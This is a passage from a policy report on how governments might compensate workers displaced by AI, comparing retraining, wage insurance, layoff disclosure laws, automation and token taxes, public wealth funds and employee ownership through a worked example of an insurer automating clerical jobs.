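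Job-search help may be more useful than a long course for some office workers. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) estimated that the programme raised pay for everyone in the study, with the largest gains among older workers. Being selected for the programme improved the chance of finding work less for better-educated and higher-paid people, but it still cut their time on benefits by nearly two weeks.

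Leibenluft favours sectoral training, in which providers work with employers to prepare people for jobs in demand locally. Research has found that these programmes have large and lasting benefits. But they depend on employers needing the workers, and AI could change which skills employers want before a course ends. A clerk who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that software now does much of that work too.

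None of this evidence comes from people who lost their jobs to AI. It shows how well training worked when demand for workers was growing in other occupations, and it would be less useful if AI reduced demand in most of the jobs that displaced office workers could train for.

### Making employers disclose AI layoffs

To run a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for automation, administrators would need to identify which layoffs automation caused. Employers are the obvious source of this information, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now make companies disclose AI's role in layoffs.

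California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. Employers in the state already had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and the new law requires them to include information about AI when it "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The law doesn't change the existing penalties or the size of layoff that requires notice, according to the employment law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An employer that dismisses a few clerks at a time, or stops replacing those who leave, may never have to disclose anything.

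The federal WARN Act also requires 60 days' notice before many mass layoffs, but it doesn't make employers say whether AI was the cause.

Employers' honesty would depend on the consequences of their answers. Companies would have a reason to blame weak sales if naming AI as the cause of job cuts meant paying compensation, and a reason to name AI whenever it was plausible if that gave their former staff extra help at taxpayers' expense. The current rules do neither, which may make the answers more honest, but companies still have to consider investors and their own reputation.

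Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. A scheme that relied on employers' stated reasons would therefore have covered 21% of the cuts announced in that period of 2026, and more than twice as many cuts as a year earlier.

### Proposals in 2026

Several proposals would improve general insurance for workers rather than create a separate scheme for those displaced by AI. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October that would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. That provision would help workers in a deep recession, but not clerks who lose their jobs while unemployment is low elsewhere. The centre-left think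 tank Third Way also wants national standards, along with federal wage insurance.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes wage insurance and training grants in a scenario with 5% unemployment, and makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority at 10%. The national unemployment rate is a poor trigger for aid when job losses are concentrated, because one occupation can shrink drastically without raising the rate much.

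The economist Robert Litan has been proposing forms of wage insurance since the 1980s. Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) called for a federal scheme to protect workers from structural change of any kind. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan now argues for insuring workers against disruption from AI.

TAA's record gives a rough idea of what national wage insurance might cost. American employers displaced about 1.1 million long-serving workers a year between 2023 and 2025. At $3,100 per eligible worker, the yearly cost would be $3.4 billion, or about $21 for each of the roughly 160 million workers in the country. If all 1.1 million lost as much as the insurer's clerks and received half of that loss for two years with no maximum, the cost would be $22 billion, or nearly $140 per worker. Neither figure subtracts the savings on unemployment benefits or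 the extra tax revenue.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published Leibenluft's study, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for waiting. To avoid repeating TAA's mistakes, Leibenluft would set a deadline for approving help after a layoff and let funding grow with the number of displaced workers. Where help isn't universal, he suggests making everyone who loses a job in certain high-risk occupations automatically eligible. A typist whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to automation would also qualify, but nobody would have to investigate why she lost her job.

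Unemployment insurance also does not reach many people who are entitled to it. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this to confusing rules and a complicated application process. Raising benefits does not help eligible people who never apply.

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting workers choose between a state fund and one run by a union or another certified worker organisation. The fund would pay their benefits, help them look for work and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would both contribute through payroll, and the federal government would add subsidies. If many people at high risk of layoffs chose a union fund, the state would still have to transfer enough money to cover their benefits.

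Solidarity Insurance is meant to strengthen unions as well as help the unemployed. It would give workers a personal reason to deal with a union, much as in Olson's by-product theory, and keep some of them in touch with one after a layoff. Unions in Sweden and Denmark already have close links with unemployment funds. In polling by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against.

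*Resilient by Design* proposes two layers of support that combine both approaches. People displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A broader income guarantee would matter more if AI caused lasting joblessness, and it could reach the school-leaver because it wouldn't depend on having lost a job.

### Who pays in the end

Whoever pays may pass the cost on to others. An employer that pays a tax on wages can offer smaller raises, and economists generally expect workers to bear much of such taxes in the long run. Insurers may also raise premiums if they all face the same cost, but if only one insurer pays severance, it is less able to raise its premiums.

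| Scheme | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers, through a payroll tax | Mostly workers in general, through lower wages |
| Severance pay | The employer making the layoffs | Its shareholders, or its workers if they accepted lower pay in return |
| Public retraining | Government | Taxpayers, and trainees who give up wages |
| Wage insurance under TAA | Federal government | Possibly nobody, if savings cover the cost, and otherwise taxpayers |
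| Solidarity Insurance | Employers, workers and the federal government | Mostly workers, and taxpayers for the subsidies |

American employers who lay off more people generally pay a higher unemployment tax rate, so the insurer bears some of the cost of dismissing its clerks. A flat payroll tax would spread that cost to firms that dismiss nobody. Who bears the cost of Litan's transition insurance and Equitable Growth's proposals likewise depends on how they are funded. A payroll tax would fall mainly on workers, while an income tax would take more from people with high incomes. Leibenluft suggests taxing those who profit most from AI, which might put more of the cost on shareholders.

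Workers can also pay for their own protection. The Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, published a proposal for voluntary accounts that workers could draw on while unemployed, keeping any unused money at retirement. These accounts would help a clerk get through a few months without work, but they spread her loss over her own lifetime instead of sharing it with the people who gained from automation.

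### Idleness, careers and towns

Critics say that such payments discourage work. A clerk who gives up $400 a week in unemployment benefits for a $40,000-a-year job, which pays about $770 a week, gains only $370 a week before tax, so she may search for longer. *Resilient by Design* reports that research generally finds this effect to be limited, though not zero, and that it matters less when jobs are scarce. In the studies that Hyman and colleagues cite, each dollar of net public spending on unemployment insurance is usually worth between 40 cents and $1 to the people who receive it.

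Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that earlier safety nets did little for workers changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else, and that expanding them in response to AI could leave millions idle. The 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) supports their argument, but Hyman's later study is evidence against it. Their objection is weakest against wage insurance, which pays people only once they are working and, in the American study, got them back to work sooner.

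A stronger objection is that no likely payment replaces what displaced workers lose. The workers in that study had earned about $48,000 a year on average. Over the next four years, those just too young for wage insurance earned roughly 36% of what they would have earned at their old pay. Eligibility raised that to about 45%. American unions called TAA "burial insurance", because it offered a little money in place of the job. A payment also can't restore a clerk's seniority or make her 15 years of experience useful to another employer.

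Payments to individuals help their towns a little. If the insurer's 500 clerks all lived in one town and each received $10,000 a year in wage insurance, together they would recover $5 million of the $10 million a year they had lost, and local shops would keep some of their customers. But the payments would end after two years, and the town would still need a new employer.

The United States has spent very little on replacing lost employers. After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, a programme of loans and grants for affected communities took more than three years to begin paying out, and received less than $45 million in all. In 2009 Congress created a broader programme for towns hurt by trade, but had repealed it by 2012.

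## Taxing automation and sharing its ownership

Payments to displaced workers need funding and do little to change firms' decisions to automate. A tax on automation could raise the money and might also slow automation. Supporters of such taxes often merge three aims: preventing automation that costs society more than it saves, redistributing some of the gains, and raising money for the government.

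These aims can conflict. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own revenue, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. The insurer, for example, saves $40,000 a year for each clerk it replaces with software. A tax of $39,000 per replaced clerk would raise $19.5 million a year but save no jobs, while a tax of $41,000 would save all 500 jobs but raise nothing.

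A corrective tax equals the harm a decision does to others, so it would save the jobs only if automating them was wasteful. If the clerks' extra pay was a worker rent, each clerk loses $20,000 a year, so the tax would be $20,000 a year per job. The insurer would still automate, and the tax would raise the $10 million a year needed to repay the clerks. If the clerks could earn only $15,000 elsewhere, the tax would be $45,000 per job and the insurer would keep the clerks.

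### When displaced workers can't borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast because displaced workers can't borrow while they move to new work. Suppose a dismissed clerk will earn $20,000 this year, while she looks for a job, and $40,000 next year. She would like to borrow against next year's pay, but nobody will lend to her.

Suppose that automating costs $100 of output this year and adds $110 next year. Shareholders who want a 5% return would approve, because $110 next year is worth about $105 today. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the clerk this year as next year, so she would value next year's $110 at only $55 today. Firms go ahead because they decide by what the gains are worth to shareholders.

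In Beraja and Zorzi's model, much of the output gain from automation arrives late, because workers take time to change occupation. Slowing automation leaves more to consume in the early years, when displaced workers need it most. Even a government that doesn't care about inequality should therefore tax automation while workers are moving and stop once they have moved. In their simulation, the best policy at least halves the speed of automation. This is worth about as much as a 4% rise in consumption, or 6% if the government also values equality.

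Large enough payments to displaced workers would remove the problem without a tax on automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can manage this, since the taxes that fund the payments cause harm too and many eligible workers might not claim them. They simulated a payment of $10,000 to each displaced worker and found smaller benefits than from slowing automation. The payment helped workers at first but did little about their inability to borrow later.

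Their argument also covers offshoring and anything else that displaces workers, so it doesn't justify singling out machines.

### Taxes meant to reduce inequality

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue for a temporary tax on robots to reduce inequality. In their model, people already trained for routine jobs can't move to other work, and taxing robots makes employers more willing to hire them. Once these workers retire, the best tax is zero, because younger workers chose their occupations knowing what robots could do.

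"Temporary" could mean several decades, since a 25-year-old routine worker may not retire for 40 years. The argument also relies on young people being able to tell which occupations are safe. That was probably easier with factory robots than with AI, which has moved quickly into work that recently seemed secure.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive the size of the tax from automation's effect on wage inequality. In words, the tax on a robot, as a share of its value, is

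(the benefit of the smaller wage gaps that one fewer robot would bring) / (the value of the robot)

To estimate the benefit, a researcher needs to know how an extra robot changes pay at each level of the wage distribution, and how much the government gains from shifting pay between those levels. That gain depends on income tax, which already narrows wage gaps but discourages some work. If removing a $100,000 robot narrowed wage gaps by an amount worth $2,000 to the government, the tax would be 2%.

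MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that the tax they find is small, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given current American income taxes. At those rates, the insurer would pay $100,000 to $370,000 a year on its $10 million of software and would still save more than $19 million. Costinot and Werning say the tax may even need to fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. Their formula depends on how much one more robot adds to inequality, which can be little even when robots as a whole have added a lot.

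### A tax equal to the sales that rivals lose

In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its layoffs cost other firms. The corrective tax on each automated job is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the spending lost when a worker is displaced and N is the number of firms. A firm already bears 1/N of the loss itself, so the tax covers the rest. With four firms, the tax on replacing a $60,000 clerk is $15,750 a year. It reduces the share of jobs that firms automate from 61% to 35%, the level that gives them the highest combined profit.

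The right tax depends heavily on how much displaced workers lose. If they lost 25% of their income rather than the 70% in the illustration, the tax would be $5,625. Better AI would require a higher tax, because firms would then automate partly to take customers from one another. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the government would have to subsidise automation instead.

In this model, a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, does not change firms' decisions to automate. Employed and displaced people receive the same amount, so each layoff still reduces spending by as much as before. The extra spending could also attract more firms into the industry, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the sales lost to its own layoffs.

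Taxing profits doesn't change the decision to automate either. If automating a job adds $10,000 to profit, a 40% tax leaves $6,000, and the firm still does better by automating. This is an advantage for a government that only wants revenue, because it can tax the gains without discouraging automation.

### Whether tax codes already favour machines

American employers pay 7.65% of a worker's wage in payroll taxes, so an insurer that pays a clerk $60,000 owes another $4,590. If software could do the same work for $62,000, the insurer would save $2,590 by replacing her, even though the software costs more than her wage. If her wage reflects what she could produce elsewhere, the insurer would be wasting resources to avoid a tax. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that governments should begin by removing biases like this one.

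The bias is probably smaller than $4,590, because workers bear much of the payroll tax through lower wages. With software at $20,000 per clerk, the insurer would replace its clerks under any plausible payroll tax. Removing the bias would matter mainly where software and workers cost nearly the same.

Tax rules for investment are more disputed. American firms can deduct the full cost of much of their equipment from taxable profit in the first year, rather than over the equipment's life. They also deduct wages at once, so this rule alone doesn't favour machines over workers. But a firm that borrows to buy a machine can often deduct the interest as well.

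Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants new deduction rules that would treat automation and labour roughly equally. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, objects to treating data centres worse than other investments.

The tax code also favours owners over workers once the money has been earned. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of possible taxes, Ramzanali (2026) notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour and that income from capital is taxed more lightly.

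### Defining automation, and keeping it in the country

Tax officials can count robots more easily than they can identify automation. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking what counts as one robot. The insurer's software might read forms, detect fraud and help the remaining staff answer questions, all under one licence. Some governments have avoided the problem by taxing machines that are easy to recognise. Beraja and Zorzi mention taxes on automated cashiers in Geneva and autonomous vehicles in Nevada.

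Narrow taxes like these are easier to collect, but firms can avoid them by automating in some other way.

Production may also move abroad, particularly if the tax falls on data centres. An American insurer can use a model that runs in Canada. A tax on the insurer's use of AI would cover foreign models too, though Rajan notes that officials would find payments to foreign providers harder to track. Neither kind of tax would stop a foreign competitor from automating and selling more cheaply.

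Opponents also expect a tax to lower productivity. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation lowers prices and increases spending, which creates more jobs than it eliminates. That may be true overall, but displaced workers may not get the new jobs. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation reduces total output over time, but the benefit of higher consumption in the early years outweighs that loss.

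### Who bears a robot tax

A firm may pass an automation tax on to its customers or workers. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they will invest less in the taxed activity until its after-tax return is as high as before. Workers would then have less equipment, and their wages would fall.

This reasoning applies best to workers whom the equipment makes more productive. A tax can raise the pay of workers the equipment would replace, though other people may lose much more than those workers gain. Humlum simulated both effects in the 2019 version of his study of Danish robots. He compared a ten-year 30% tax on the cost of adopting robots with a permanent one. The table gives the total effects, converted to their value in 2019, as percentages of that year's GDP.

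| | Temporary tax | Permanent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Current production workers in manufacturing | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| All current and future workers | −1.21 | −1.00 |
| Manufacturers' profits | −4.14 | −10.58 |
| Tax revenue | +2.39 | +9.41 |

Manufacturers bear most of the burden of a temporary tax on robots, but workers as a group also lose because firms adopt fewer robots and become less efficient. The tax is meant to help production workers, but they gain very little. For older production workers, it is worth 0.2 to 0.3% of their remaining lifetime earnings, whereas robots cost some production workers as much as 6%. Humlum calculates that a government would have to value a production worker's gain 50 to 100 times as much as an average worker's loss to justify the tax as a way to help production workers.

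The temporary tax slows automation more than the permanent one while it lasts. By 2029, 43% of manufacturers have robots under it, compared with 48% under the permanent tax and 56% without a tax. But many firms wait for the temporary tax to expire, so the government collects little while the economy still loses the benefit of the delayed robots. For each dollar of revenue, workers and firms together lose $2.24 under the temporary tax and $1.23 under the permanent one. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax might last for decades, which would give firms less reason to wait it out.

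Either tax could raise more than enough revenue to compensate workers for their losses, if the government gave the money to the right people and accepted lower profits. Humlum warns that he didn't account for the possibility that some manufacturers would close, which would hurt workers further.

Humlum's simulation mainly shows that a robot tax is a poor way to get money to production workers. It doesn't refute Beraja and Zorzi, because Humlum assumes that the pace of automation is efficient apart from firms' market power, and so leaves out the benefit they expect from slowing it.

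### The token tax bill

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the most detailed American proposal to tax AI because of job losses. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced it in August, and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described it in September. A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word, that a language model processes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

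A large AI company would pay the greater of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the two measures keep companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. He prefers it to a tax on profits because it would raise more money as firms used more AI, whereas profits may have nothing to do with AI.

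The bill's tax rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, explains that the bill uses the U-4 rate, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they don't expect to find any. This trigger would raise the tax even in a recession unrelated to AI. Like other triggers based on national unemployment, it could also miss heavy job losses in a single occupation.

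All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, local governments, colleges, non-profit organisations and others to hire people. The jobs would be in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure, and would come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training.

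At the starting rates, the tax would have almost no effect on the insurer. If all $10 million it spends on software counted as AI revenue, and the software company passed on the whole tax, the insurer would pay $300,000 more a year and still save $19.7 million. The tax would have to reach 200% before the insurer preferred to keep its clerks. The $300,000 would pay for five public jobs at $60,000 each, compared with the 500 jobs the insurer cut.

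In an article for The American Prospect, Casar writes that the tax is meant to slow job losses and fund new jobs. Judging by the calculation, it would do little to slow job losses unless the rates rose enormously. It could fund many jobs if AI revenue became very large, but a clerk who had already found work at $40,000 would probably get nothing.

Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, would owe the tax themselves if they used the models to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Officials would then have to determine why a company employs fewer people, which is also what makes it hard to decide who qualifies for targeted compensation.

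The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to two committees, and PRIA lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Leddy quotes a tax specialist at the accounting firm PwC who had heard nothing from Republicans in favour of an AI tax.

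### Other ways to raise the money

Several Democrats would tax data centres instead of AI use. Senator Ron Wyden proposed ending some of their tax breaks and taxing their operators' revenue, and wants to prioritise people harmed by AI when spending the proceeds. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a temporary fund for workers, paid for by a charge linked to AI infrastructure. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and protecting public land.

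Rajan prefers a low token tax that rises gradually, combined with a tax credit for firms that train workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed, even with a different employer. This would give firms a reason to teach skills that are useful at other firms, which they normally avoid paying for.

If the aim is only to raise money, taxing consumption or capital income is probably better than taxing the tools that firms use. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce something else. A tax on the insurer's software might lead the company to process claims in a more expensive way, while a tax on a chatbot that people use for entertainment wouldn't distort production in this way.

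Gordon and Patel recommend higher taxes on income from capital, such as profits and gains on shares. They cite a study of AI's possible effects on the federal budget. In that study, debt ends up lowest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the savings go to wealthy owners, because faster growth and higher profits still bring in revenue. Even then, debt keeps rising relative to the economy, partly because the government taxes those profits lightly. Some AI companies also make no profit yet, so a tax on their profits would raise nothing at first.

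### Public funds that own shares in AI companies

A government could own shares in companies instead of taxing their profits each year. A public wealth fund holds such shares on behalf of all citizens and may pay each of them a dividend. Alaska has paid one for decades from a fund built on oil revenue. The amount varies widely, from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national wealth fund for AI. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics would issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving each existing shareholder's stake.

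The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. Congress would allocate the money to direct payments to the public and services such as health care. An independent commission would vote the fund's shares and could pursue goals such as workers' welfare even when these conflicted with profits.

Shareholders would bear most of the cost, as LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues, because they would own a smaller part of the same companies. Investors might also put less money into new AI companies if they expected the government to take half.

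The insurer isn't an AI company, so the fund would own none of it. But if a similar fund owned half of the insurer's shares and paid out half of the extra $10 million in profit, each of about 340 million Americans would receive 1.5 cents a year. If 1,000 firms automated in the same way, each person, including a clerk who had lost $20,000 a year, would receive about $15 a year.

A much larger fund would help only a little more. A fund that pays out 5% a year would give each person about $147 each year for every $1 trillion it held. It would need to hold $136 trillion to replace the clerk's lost pay through an equal dividend.

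The dividend is small because it goes to everyone, but for the same reason it is one of the few ways to reach people who can't prove a loss, such as school-leavers. It can share diffuse gains with people who own no stock, but displaced workers would still need insurance.

### Employee shares and individual accounts

Employees can also own part of the firm they work for, usually through a trust or by receiving some of their pay in shares. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because retraining and compensation offer only temporary relief.

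Sharing ownership of the insurer among its employees would replace little of the clerks' lost pay. Suppose 5,000 employees, including the 500 clerks, own it equally. The software's extra $10 million in profit gives each of them $2,000 a year, so the 4,500 who keep their jobs have a reason to vote for the software. A dismissed clerk who keeps her shares is still $18,000 a year worse off, and many plans require people to sell their shares when they leave. The extra profit would replace the 500 clerks' lost pay only if they owned the entire company.

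Employee shares can also increase workers' risk. If a rival with cheaper software takes the insurer's customers, a clerk may lose her job just as her shares fall in value.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, employee ownership slightly reduces excessive automation, because workers spend some of the profits they receive. With four firms, giving workers all the profits would only lower the share of jobs automated from 61% to 56%. Owners wouldn't share profits voluntarily to increase sales, because each dollar they gave away would bring their own firm only 12.5 cents in sales.

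Individual capital accounts are a third way to spread ownership. The government, an employer or a charity deposits money in an investment account in each person's name. These accounts can hold shares in thousands of companies, so a worker doesn't depend on one firm for both pay and savings. She also keeps the account when she changes jobs.

Small deposits take a long time to grow. A deposit of $1,000 at birth that earned 5% a year would be worth about $7,000 at age 40, enough to cover four months of the clerk's lost pay. She would need $400,000 to draw $20,000 a year at the same return without using up her savings. A new scheme would also do little for a clerk who is already 58.

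### Comparing the instruments

The table compares these policies with wage insurance.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | Does it change the decision to automate? | Are named losers made whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective automation tax | Firms that automate, and partly their customers and workers | Whoever the government chooses | Yes | Only if they receive enough of the revenue |
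| Temporary robot tax | Mostly firms that buy robots, and workers through lower efficiency | Workers whom robots would replace, and the government | Mostly delays it | No |
| Token tax bill | AI companies, and probably the firms that use AI | People hired into publicly funded jobs | Hardly, at the starting rates | No |
| Equal tax treatment of workers and software | Firms that use software, or taxpayers if payroll taxes fall | Workers who cost about as much as software | Yes, in close cases | No |
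| Higher taxes on profits | Mostly shareholders | Whoever the government chooses | Little | Only if they receive enough of the revenue |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone equally | No | No |
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders of the companies it covers | Everyone, through dividends or services | Only if it uses its votes to do so | No |
| Employee shares | Existing shareholders, or workers who accept lower pay | Mostly current staff | Slightly | No |
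| Individual capital accounts | Whoever makes the deposits | Account holders, mostly years later | No | No |
| Wage insurance | Government, unless savings cover the cost | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs | Little | Partly, for a limited time |
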